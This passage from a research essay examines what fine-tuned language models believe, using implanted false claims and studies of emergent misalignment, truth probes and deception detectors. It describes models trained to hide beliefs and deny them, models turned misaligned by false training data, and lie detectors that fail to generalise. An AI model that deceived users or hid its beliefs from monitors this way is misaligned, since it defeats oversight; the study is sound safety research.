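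Schwitzgebel distinguishes Ellen from someone who is 60% confident of the rule about Spanish nouns. Ellen is quite sure of the rule in some situations and quite sure it is wrong in others. He lists low confidence as one way of fitting a stereotype imperfectly, so low confidence and in-between belief can overlap, but a single confidence level wouldn't predict what Ellen does.

Bets can distinguish a steady, intermediate confidence from confidence that changes with the task. Suppose a model is offered one bet that is worthwhile if the inverse-cube law has at least a 20% chance of being true, and another that is worthwhile only above 80%. If its confidence is a steady 50%, it should take the first and decline the second whatever it is doing. If it acts as though the probability is 95% while solving problems and 5% while criticising, it should take both bets while solving problems and decline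 both while criticising. Its average confidence across the two situations is also 50%, so researchers who pooled the results would miss the split. Smolin and Wilder's method could check for this by testing whether a single probability predicts the model's choices in both situations.

An investigator can be unsure what a model believes even if the model's belief is not in-between. Schwitzgebel says his verdict on Ellen doesn't depend on our ignorance, because we could know everything about how she would respond and still have no simple answer about whether she has the belief. In practice, an investigator's uncertainty can look like in-between belief. If a model rejects the inverse-cube law in 5 of 10 critiques, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If it does so in 500 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%, and too few trials can no longer explain the mixed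 responses.

More trials won't remove every kind of uncertainty, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Changing the context to find out what a model believes may therefore change its belief or lead it to play a role, and it is difficult to tell which has happened.

The idea of two full beliefs comes from work on fragmentation, the thesis that a person's beliefs can form separate groups that may contradict each other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, cite an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a certain railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel, but he had never considered the three beliefs together.

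Philosophers disagree about what separates the groups. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the mind stores representations in different places and uses different stores on different occasions. Andy Egan, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo accept fragmentation without stored representations of this kind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that approach restates the facts instead of explaining them.

Researchers could test for fragmentation by running a full set of tests in each context. While the model is solving physics problems, they could ask it to state the law, explain it, draw consequences from it and defend it, then do the same while it is criticising a text. If the model had two full beliefs, its answers would agree within each context and conflict between contexts. If it defended the inverse-cube law in a problem-solving session but calculated orbits with the inverse-square law, it wouldn't have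 a full belief even in that context.

Schwitzgebel could still call the fragmented model an in-between case overall, since neither belief would govern its behaviour in general. Fragmentation would then explain the model's dispositional profile, the full pattern of how it would respond in different circumstances.

### Which explanation fits the gravity model

The gravity claim is unusually hard to believe consistently because it conflicts with so much else. Slocum and colleagues raise one complication themselves, which is whether the length of Earth's year would change. For a planet in a circular orbit, gravity provides the force that keeps it turning:

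mv²/r = km/rⁿ

Here m is the planet's mass, v its speed, r its distance from the sun, k a constant and n the exponent in the law of gravity. The planet covers 2πr in one orbit, so v = 2πr/T, where T is the length of its year. Substituting this gives

T² = 4π²rⁿ⁺¹/k

One can choose k so that Earth's year stays the same, but that determines the years of the other planets. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth. With n = 2, its year is 5.2^1.5, or about 12 Earth years, as astronomers observe. With n = 3, it is 5.2², or about 27. A model that fully believed the inverse-cube law would have to give up Jupiter's 12-year orbit or find a way to explain it. If it kept both without noticing the conflict, it would resemble Lewis and his railway. A model could much more easily believe the wrong oven temperature consistently.

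Intermediate confidence seems the least natural explanation for the gravity model. The model used the inverse-cube law in its calculations and then called the law false, whereas a model with 50% confidence in the law should have hedged in both tasks. But Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous responses when they calculate belief rates, so their headline figures could leave out a lot of hedging.

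The known conflict is between the model's behavior on different tasks, so it fits two full beliefs as well as it fits in-between belief. The model's estimates about distant planets don't settle this, because they don't show whether all its dispositions agree within any one context. Nobody has run the matched tests, so much ordinary uncertainty also remains. In-between belief describes the existing results reasonably well, though partly because it commits us to little about what produces them.

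### Objections from representationalists

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that Schwitzgebel's cases seem to have no answer only because he leaves out the details that would settle them. In one case, a person gradually forgets an old friend's name over many years, until she can't recall it but can still pick it out of a list. They would ask whether she has lost the stored name or only some of her access to it. Access can vary by degrees, because more or fewer mental systems can use a representation, with more or less effort. Similarly, a fine-tuned model might still store 350 °F in a form that it can use when writing oven code but not when answering a direct question.

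Schwitzgebel reasonably replies that storing a representation isn't enough for belief. Early visual processing uses representations that nobody would call beliefs. Representationalists also require a belief to play a certain role, and a representation may play only part of it. Schwitzgebel treats knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. On this view, a model could know the figure 350 °F, in the sense of being able to produce it, without tending to rely on it.

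Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that people like Juliet have egalitarian and racist beliefs in separate fragments, and that conscious planning and speech draw on one fragment while low-level behaviour draws on the other. Schwitzgebel asked what it adds to say that she believes both claims. They answer that doing so captures something true about how her mind is organised. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also defend representationalism but reach a different conclusion. They discuss a version of the case in which Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful. They think she has only the egalitarian belief, and that her reactions are also affected by an unconscious state that is not a belief of the same kind.

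Two representationalist papers therefore give different accounts of roughly the same person. This supports Schwitzgebel's complaint in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind is built. But the complaint is weaker for language models than for people, because researchers can examine a model's weights and change its activations. If they found two separate mechanisms that used different laws of gravity, and could switch off either without affecting the other, it would be odd to deny that this was evidence about what the model believed.

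Causation is a harder problem for Schwitzgebel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositions don't provide the mechanism by which beliefs produce actions, though they accept that knowing someone's dispositions can help us predict what she will do. Similarly, a glass's fragility doesn't break it unless something hits it. Schwitzgebel replies that we can still properly say the glass broke because it was fragile, so "because" doesn't always introduce a hidden mechanism. That may be enough to defend the everyday use of "belief", but it isn't much help to a developer who wants to stop a model from writing 450 °F into oven code, since knowing that the model is an in-between case doesn't tell her what to change.

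The philosopher Devin Curry offers a possible compromise. He thinks a superficial account of what he calls "attitudes of belief" is compatible with a deep account of "cognitive states of belief", as long as nobody confuses the two. The gravity model could have an in-between attitude and two well-defined internal states that produce it. This distinction seems sensible, though it means giving up on using one word for both.

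Moore and Botterill also object that "in-between belief" lumps together several different things. They explain the forgotten name as a failure of access. They think a man who feels sure of God in church but not in debate has conflicting beliefs, and that Juliet's reactions come from a separate unconscious process. Schwitzgebel distinguishes various patterns too, including partial forgetting, self-deception and failing to draw an obvious conclusion. But he distinguishes them mainly by how people respond, whereas Moore and Botterill want to know what causes the responses.

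Their more fundamental objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype. What you do when you believe it is 6.30 a.m. depends on whether you want to sleep or catch a train. It's hard to list anything that people typically do because they believe that Napoleon died on St Helena, apart from saying so when asked. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with desires and other mental states, so a belief can't consist in a pattern of behaviour.

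The point about desires matters because fine-tuning could change a model's goals as well as its beliefs. Researchers can limit this problem by giving the model the same explicit goal in every test, such as producing a cake that isn't burnt. The point about Napoleon seems somewhat overstated, because believing that he died on St Helena also disposes people to conclude that he died on an island and outside France. Still, such a claim has fewer practical consequences than one about an oven temperature. For an implanted claim about Roman concrete, researchers may have little to compare besides the model's assertions and a few inferences.

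The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no clear answer to what someone really believes "at the personal level", even when we know which representations she has. They think that when there is no clear answer, her representations explain why.

### When to stop looking

Schwitzgebel writes that once all the relevant dispositions are clear, "the case is closed". This could be a bad rule for research on language models, because whenever two tests disagree, a researcher could declare the model an in-between case and stop investigating, although the disagreement might come from a badly worded prompt or a faulty probe.

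But Schwitzgebel means only that there is no further question about what the subject really believes. He leaves open why her dispositions fit the stereotype in some respects and not in others, and says that this question invites scientific research. In an earlier blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he also says he would abandon dispositionalism if science identified the particular structure that a person has when she believes something.

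The condition that all the dispositions be clear is also very hard to meet. Nobody has come close to doing so for the gravity model, so by Schwitzgebel's standard the question is still unresolved. Even after matched tests, a conclusion that the model has an in-between belief would be provisional, because another kind of task might show a pattern researchers had missed.

### A sample profile for the cake model

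Schwitzgebel says that to describe an in-between case carefully, we should state where the subject fits the stereotype and where she deviates from it, look for a recognisable pattern, and indicate which dispositions matter most for the purpose at hand. The table does this, with invented numbers, for a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F. In every task, the model has the same weights, the same neutral system prompt and the goal of helping the user bake a good cake. The last column gives the average on comparable tasks for 20 cooking facts that fine-tuning left alone.

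| Task (200 trials each) | Fits 450 °F | Fits 350 °F | Unclear | Untouched facts: response fits the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the baking temperature | 96% | 1% | 3% | 99% |
| Write a recipe | 90% | 7% | 3% | 97% |
| Budget for oven maintenance | 62% | 21% | 17% | 85% |
| Repeat the answer after "Are you sure?" | 74% | 15% | 11% | 92% |
| Write oven code with an alarm for burning | 31% | 66% | 3% | 96% |
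| Explain why a cake baked at 450 °F burnt | 18% | 77% | 5% | 94% |
| Find the error in a text that recommends 450 °F | 27% | 68% | 5% | 91% |

With 200 trials, each percentage for the cake claim is uncertain by up to about seven points, so chance can't explain the main differences. The table includes unclear responses because frequent hedging would suggest middling confidence. The model hedges little here except in the budgets, where it is often vague about the untouched facts as well.

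A written description to go with these figures might read as follows:

The model gives 450 °F when someone asks for a temperature or a recipe, and it usually plans on that basis. It tends to rely on 350 °F when the task draws attention to burning or to a possible mistake. Beyond direct answers, its budgets usually fit the implanted claim, while its code usually fits the original. It is much more consistent about facts that the fine-tuning did not target. It is fair to say that the model believes 450 °F to someone who wants to know what its recipes will say, but not to someone who plans to run its oven code.

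The pattern resembles that of Ellen, who follows her rule about Spanish nouns until an exception comes to mind. Researchers could test the resemblance by asking the model for a recipe and mentioning that the last cake had a burnt crust. If the model works like Ellen, the share of its recipes that use 350 °F should rise far above 7%. If the share hardly changes, researchers need a different description of the pattern.

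Probe readings and recovery tests belong in a separate part of the record, as evidence about what causes the profile. For example, a probe might show that the model represents 350 °F as true only in tasks that mention burning, which would help explain the figures in the table.

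## Whether internal disagreement predicts later behaviour

Suppose two fine-tuned models both answer 450 °F in every test, but a truth probe classifies that figure as true in one and false in the other. A superficialist, who holds that a model's behaviour determines what it believes, can ignore this difference if it never affects what the models do. But if the models later act differently in some other situation, the probe has predicted behaviour that the tests missed, and the superficialist would have to treat its readings as useful evidence. People who hold that internal representations determine belief need such predictions too, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

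Fine-tuning can leave a model with information that it mostly stops using for the new task. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on symbols from a process with hidden states, for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe. They then fine-tuned the networks on choices that depended on only part of that belief. Information from the ignored part was still 98% as easy to decode as before, at least where it helped to predict the next symbol. But changing the ignored part had only 15% of its former effect on the networks' choices. The networks still used it to predict symbols, so information that has lost most of its effect on one kind of output may still affect another.

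A probe should also improve on predictions made from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder predicted most of a strong model's decisions from its stated probabilities, without looking inside it.

### Training on increasingly wrong answers

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to state things it believes are false makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, as training on harmful advice does in emergent misalignment. The researchers used questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question, then made it more wrong in each of three rewrites. Another model rated the answers for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, one model answered Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle level, and "floating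 in the Gulf of Mexico" at the highest. The scale is evidently rough, since London is no more wrong than Madrid.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each group, and on correct answers as a control. They measured misalignment with two sets of open-ended questions unrelated to the training. One set, from the work by Jan Betley and colleagues that discovered emergent misalignment, includes a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The other set is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

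In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong solutions and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. In every domain, misalignment was greater when the original model had given the training answers a lower probability in a multiple-choice test. The correlations were above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on AISI's, though each domain has only a few data points. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell only modestly, and the drop did not consistently grow as the training answers became more wrong, so the misalignment is unlikely to be a side effect of general damage to the model.

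After training, the researchers measured belief in three ways on questions that the models hadn't seen:

| Measure | Result as the training answers became more wrong |
|---|---|
| Open answers | The model's own answers became more wrong to match |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | The model still preferred the true answer |
| Truth probe | Answers as wrong as the training answers became harder to distinguish from true ones |

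Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it is the source of the misalignment. But open answers and multiple-choice probabilities both measure the model's output, so the conflict is between two kinds of behaviour. The output can contain more information than the answer itself. In an experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model asked to judge whether items were valid always answered "yes", so it was right exactly half the time. But its scores for "yes" and "no" still differed between valid and invalid items, and moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81% without any probe.

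A behaviourist can accept the first experiment fairly easily, because the measure that predicted misalignment was the probability the original model gave to each multiple-choice option. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities could obtain it.

### Twelve facts and two framings

The second experiment changes one fact at a time, which is closer to implanting a claim about cakes. From 20 candidates, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, including the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum and the passage of Germany's Cannabis Act. They dropped events from after the model's training cutoff because the model had no belief about them to overturn.

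For each fact, a model answered 120 questions under instructions that differed between two false datasets:

- In the instructed-false dataset, the instructions told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, based on a particular false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false.
- In the immersive-false dataset, the instructions described a world in which the claim was true, including what followed from it, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

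The researchers removed these instructions before fine-tuning. Both datasets then contained only ordinary questions, such as what changed for the UK after the referendum, with answers that assumed Remain had won. The framing could affect a model trained on either dataset only through the wording of those answers.

All of the fine-tuned models stated the false claim in answers to new questions, so direct answers could not distinguish them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe to measure how far the original claim still outranked the implanted one. They call this the surviving belief in the true fact:

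surviving belief = (mean score for the original claim − mean score for the implanted claim) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose statements that Leave won score 3 on average, statements that Remain won score 1, and scores on unrelated prompts have a standard deviation of 4. The surviving belief is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. If the Remain statements scored 4 instead, it would be −0.25, and the implanted claim would score higher than the original.

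Among models trained on the instructed-false answers, those with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The exception was a claim about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict.

The immersive-false answers produced less misalignment than the instructed-false ones on all 12 facts with Betley's questions and on 11 with AISI's, where the two framings tied for a claim about mitochondria. The differences were large for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, but close to zero for some recent events, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel prize. Most models trained on the immersive-false answers also had a surviving belief below zero.

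Developers could not easily have predicted this from the training data. Two content filters flagged at most about 2% of any false dataset as harmful, but they flagged at least three quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. If surviving belief predicts misalignment, developers who update a model's knowledge have a practical reason to measure it.

### Other explanations for the correlation

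With only 12 facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible, by the usual calculation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93. For a correlation of 0.96, the range is about 0.85 to 0.99. However, the 0.96 probably describes only the 11 facts that fit the pattern, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give the same figure with Pluto excluded when they compare the framings.

The probe readings and the misaligned answers also come from the same fine-tuned models. The readings "predict" behaviour in that they help to guess what a model does on another subject, but they don't come before the change they are supposed to explain.

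#### Prior belief

The strength of the original belief might explain both results. The largest ocean appears in pretraining text far more often than a recent Bundestag vote, so a false claim about the ocean should be harder to implant, and more of the original belief should survive. The ocean claim is also more blatantly false, so training on it might do more to turn the model into an assistant that says false things, whatever it believes about oceans.

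One can check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely surviving belief (s) and misalignment (m) would be related among facts with the same prior belief (p):

r(s, m given p) = (r_sm − r_sp · r_mp) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_mp²))

The reported r_sm is 0.77. If prior belief had a correlation of 0.85 with each of the other two variables (an invented figure), the partial correlation would be only about 0.17, so most of the apparent relationship would come from prior belief. With 12 facts, though, any such estimate would be very uncertain.

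The comparison between framings is better evidence because it holds the fact, and therefore the prior belief, constant. But the two sets of answers are worded differently. A simple classifier that counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not been trained on. The instructed-false answers also shifted activations further in a direction associated with sycophancy for all seven facts the researchers checked. Text from a model instructed to mislead may contain traces of that purpose, and another model could learn from them without believing the claim any less.

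Surviving belief can't be the whole explanation. At the same level of surviving belief, models trained on the immersive-false answers were less misaligned, and their misalignment rose more slowly as surviving belief increased. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the immersive answers give the model a coherent world to believe in. This is plausible, but it means that either the probe doesn't capture something important about the model's belief or the misalignment partly comes from something else.

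#### Subtle and obvious errors

Other studies do not find that more obvious errors cause more misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that subtle errors often had about as much effect on dishonesty as severe ones, and sometimes more.

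These results count against the rule that the more wrong an answer is, the more damage it does, but they don't refute the hypothesis about belief. A capable model may disbelieve a subtle error as firmly as an absurd one. Bad health advice is also harmful, unlike the answers about oceans and referendums, and that harm could hide any effect of disbelief.

#### Probe readings that point in opposite directions

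The conflict between the two experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues is harder to explain. In the first, misalignment rose as the probe became less able to distinguish true answers from false ones. In the second, misalignment was greater where the probe still strongly favoured the original claim. Someone who had only the probe readings from the first experiment might conclude that models become misaligned when they accept false answers rather than when they reject them.

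Both results can still be described as inconsistency, but they rely on different measures. In the first experiment, the multiple-choice probabilities favour the truth, while the probe increasingly does not. In the second, the probe provides the evidence that the original belief survived.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that misalignment training rotates the truth direction, so a probe could become less accurate as a model becomes more misaligned, even if the model still distinguishes truth from falsehood as well as before. This would help explain the first experiment, but it would less easily explain the second, in which the more misaligned models had larger gaps between the original and implanted claims. To check, researchers could measure how well the same probes separate true from false statements on unrelated topics in each fine-tuned model.

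Surviving belief also depends on its denominator, the spread of scores on unrelated prompts, much as the calibrated scores of Sturgeon and colleagues depend on their scale. If fine-tuning halved that spread, surviving belief would double even if the scores for Leave and Remain stayed the same. Researchers should therefore report the spread and the raw gap between the Leave and Remain scores, as well as the ratio.

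### An intervention that could show cause

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested whether a decoded belief affects what a model does. They studied two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. One version was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the other on the flights that users actually preferred. Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions.

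The researchers then replaced part of each model's activations with activations typical of a user with a particular preference. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have and stayed the same otherwise. The model with Bayesian training scored 0.77. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, so its decoded beliefs had little detectable influence on its recommendations. Even in the Bayesian-trained model, changing the activations for one token at one layer had no effect, and changing the belief in the upper layers did not change the answer, although the belief could be decoded there. An intervention may therefore fail because it is too small or in the wrong place.

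This method is hard to apply to beliefs that survive fine-tuning. The Brexit referendum plays no part in a model's answer to a question about ruling the world, so there may be no representation of the referendum's result to change. Researchers would have to vary the belief before or during the training that causes misalignment.

They could do this by first training copies of the same model on different synthetic documents, then training all the copies on the same instructed-false answers about Brexit. The fact, the starting model and the wording of the final training data would then be the same for every copy.

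| Documents in the first stage | Answers in the second stage are easy to predict | Model believes Remain won | Misalignment if disbelief is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain won the referendum | Yes | Yes | Low |
| An assistant keeps falsely claiming that Remain won | Yes | No | High |
| An unrelated subject | No | No | High |

The comparison with documents about the false-speaking assistant matters because a model that already expects the second-stage answers will have a lower loss on them, so training on them should change its weights less. Without it, low misalignment in the believing model could just mean that the model learned less in the second stage. Researchers would also have to check that the first stage changed belief as intended and did not cause misalignment by itself. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have not tested synthetic document finetuning, so nobody knows whether their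 correlation holds for claims implanted this way.

Existing interventions show that character traits can affect misalignment, but not that internal disagreement predicts later behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a feature of GPT-4o's activations that they interpret as a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering towards honesty on a Llama 3.3 70B model that had been misaligned by training on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one steering method and to 20.8% with another.

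The honesty result fits the idea that misalignment comes from a model asserting what it disbelieves. But the steering changed the model's honesty in general, not its belief about a particular claim. False answers could equally activate a dishonest character that causes the misalignment, in which case surviving belief is only a sign of how false the answers were.

Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore alignment, which suggests a way to test this. Researchers could give the models trained on the Brexit claim the same kind of training and then measure surviving belief again. If the models were no longer misaligned but still asserted that Remain had won and still had the same surviving belief, then asserting a disbelieved claim would not be enough to cause misalignment.

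### The same answer and different responses to evidence

Misaligned answers are an indirect test of belief. If someone believes that Leave won the referendum but keeps saying that it lost, we wouldn't expect her to give malicious advice. Her response to new evidence about the result is more relevant, and two models that give the same answer can respond differently to such evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it currently predicts, from its weight, which is how many new observations it is worth. Their experiments use a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. After k heads in n tosses, an observer who began with no preference among the possible chances gives the next toss this probability of heads:

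p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Two beliefs can have the same content but different weights. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 0.5 probability of heads, but if the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 3/5, or 0.6, in the first case and only to 22/43, or about 0.51, in the second.

To measure weight, Li, Wu and colleagues showed models old evidence with various proportions of heads, added m new tosses with other proportions, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on each. If a is the effect of the old proportion and S is the effect of the new one, the weight is

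w = m · a / S

For example, with 16 new tosses, an old effect of 0.6 and a new effect of 0.2, the old belief is worth 16 × 0.6/0.2 = 48 tosses.

The researchers gave each model a full record of 64 tosses in some prompts and only the number of heads and tails in others. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. The researchers chose cases where the two forms produced almost identical estimates, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, but when asked a different question about the coin, it gave the summary five times the weight of the record. Larger models came no closer to the correct weight, but models that wrote out the counts while reasoning gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67 tosses.

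This result supports the claim that a model's current answer leaves out part of what it believes. It gives less support to the idea that the model has a hidden internal belief, because the records and summaries were in the prompts and the researchers found the difference by observing what the models did next, without using a probe. The result also fits the view that behaviour determines what a model believes, since a tendency to keep or give up a claim is a disposition. Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out the weight of the evidence again each time from the text they are given, rather than storing a count of it.

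A fine-tuned model has no such text to reread. In the nearest comparison, researchers changed the models' activations to produce the answer that a different record would have produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, 16 new tosses removed at least 88% of this change, whereas a real record kept 42% of its original effect. The result was similar in Qwen3-8B, but in Qwen3.8-27B the artificial change could last as well as the effect of a real record. Fine-tuning alters weights rather than activations, so its effects might follow either pattern.

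Li and colleagues propose comparing a model fine-tuned on examples that resemble evidence with one fine-tuned directly on the target probability. A version for implanted claims could use two models that give the same high probability to 450 °F as the temperature for baking a cake, one trained on varied documents about baking and the other on questions and answers. Researchers would first take probe readings from both models, then add reports of cakes that burnt at 450 °F to the prompt, one at a time, and count how many it took before each model switched to 350 °F. If the probe readings predicted which model would switch first, and the models' earlier answers did not, the probe would have added information about the implanted claim itself beyond the behavioural evidence.

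## How much weight each result deserves

A profile like the cake model's lists test results without weighing them. To weigh a probe reading that favours 350 °F, we would want to know how often the probe gives that reading for models that are suppressing the original claim, and how often for models that have revised their belief. Doctors learn such rates for a blood test by trying it on patients whose condition they have established another way. Tests of belief need the same kind of calibration, but researchers have few models whose beliefs they already know.

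### Why known cases are scarce

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discuss this problem for methods meant to detect deliberate deception. To test such a method, researchers need responses they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labeling them this way usually requires knowing what the model believed when it responded.

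Some false statements may be little more than reflexes, much as a stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make them believe anything. Researchers can test whether a model is trying to deceive by changing its situation and checking whether its false answers change in a way that would make sense if it had that aim, but this takes careful work for each case.

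Role-play is another source of doubt. One prompt in MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene in a novel and described its own rigid posture. MASK would label this dishonest, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation. When they asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, AI safety researcher was among its most common guesses.

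A prompt may also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept this identity under questioning and reverted only when given convincing contrary evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, asking it to stop role-playing was enough. They conclude that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself rather than just giving it an instruction to follow. The comparison is suggestive, but a model that was only following instructions might have responded in the same way, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, while "you are Qwen" does not.

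This example also makes prompted models less useful for calibration. If a plausible prompt can change a belief for the length of a conversation, a model prompted to say 450 °F might believe it, even though prompting doesn't change the weights. It could then be wrong to label the answer as something the model doesn't believe.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports such labelling problems on a large scale. The researchers asked models a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated contradictions as possible lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Detectors trained on these lies had an AUC of 0.95 on the same kinds of lie, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the pressure sometimes changed the model's belief,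 so the detector learned to recognise a change of context.

Wrong labels limit what calibration can show, even for a very good test. Suppose we try a perfect lie detector on responses labelled as lies or as honest answers, and a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong. The detector will flag 75% of the responses labelled as lies and 25% of those labelled as honest. Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that the detector is only three times as likely to flag a lie as an honest answer.

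### Workarounds and a partial reply

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda assess several ways around the problem. One, used by Wang and colleagues, is to look for statements that the model believes are false, regardless of whether it intends to deceive. This suits implanted claims well, because researchers don't need to know why a model recommends baking a cake at 450 °F. However, they still need to determine what the model believes.

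Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to say something false. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. Hollinsworth and colleagues filtered cases using written reasoning when they tested probes on models fine-tuned to have hidden goals. They kept lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag. A probe's score on those cases may be weak evidence of how well it works on a model that never mentions its belief.

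Anyone who fine-tunes a known belief into a model must still check that the model acquired it, using the same tests that need calibrating. The DeepMind researchers were initially optimistic about this seemingly more direct solution, and they cite the mixed results of Slocum and colleagues to illustrate the problem. Studying models that take actions in realistic settings might help, since a model's actions can contradict what it says, but its behavior in such settings also has more possible explanations. Detectors developed on simple cases might work on harder ones, but nobody can tell without known examples of the harder ones. The researchers consider these workarounds valuable but not sufficient alone.

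The best reply is that many factual beliefs are not very ambiguous. If a model says in every context that Paris is in France, relies on that fact in other tasks, and represents it as true, any remaining doubt about whether the model believes it is mostly philosophical. Such facts provide known cases of belief, but it is harder to find known cases of a model denying what it believes, and Cooney and colleagues tried to build some.

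The researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it discusses in its reasoning but denies in its answers. Some were trained to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers discarded any responses from the finished models whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training text had included such reasoning, so the models might have learned to write it without holding the belief. To check, the researchers tested the models on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. On such tasks, the Qwen 3.5 27B models relied on the intended gender in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 27B models did so in 78%.

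This is better evidence than most earlier studies had, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they need a method that already detects the belief somewhere, so their models exclude beliefs that no current method can find. They also say that making a belief detectable by one method may make it easier to detect by others, in which case error rates measured on these models would be too low.

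Even so, most detectors did badly. One, a probe on the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 for prompted lies but 0.65 for the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Two other detectors fell to about 0.5, which is chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible in the reasoning.

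The "Did you lie?" probe's drop from 0.81 to 0.65 matters to anyone applying error rates from prompted models to fine-tuned ones. If the probe were equally accurate on lies and honest answers, 0.81 would mean it was about 4.3 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest answer (0.81/0.19). At 0.65, it would be about 1.9 times as likely. The real ratios will differ because the researchers set the threshold to make false alarms rare. The probe still did well when they produced the hidden-gender behaviour by prompting instead of training, which suggests that fine-tuning itself weakened the probe.

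To test a probe on implanted claims, researchers can also implant true facts that the model did not know, which it has no obvious reason to reject. True facts that correct a mistake the model used to make would be better still, because there would then be an original claim for the new one to replace. To test the probe on suppression, they could use the censored Qwen3 models studied by Casademunt and colleagues. None of these tests is perfect, but if a probe fails all of them, its results on cakes deserve little weight.

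### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how such error rates should affect a conclusion. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. In odds form, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In this example, a model answers 450 °F after fine-tuning, and we start with even odds that it has suppressed its original belief or revised it. The numbers from here on are invented.

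- A truth probe favours 350 °F. This happens in 80% of suppressed models and 20% of revised ones, so the ratio is 4.
- The model's inferences follow 450 °F. This happens in 20% of suppressed models and 60% of revised ones, so the ratio is 1/3.
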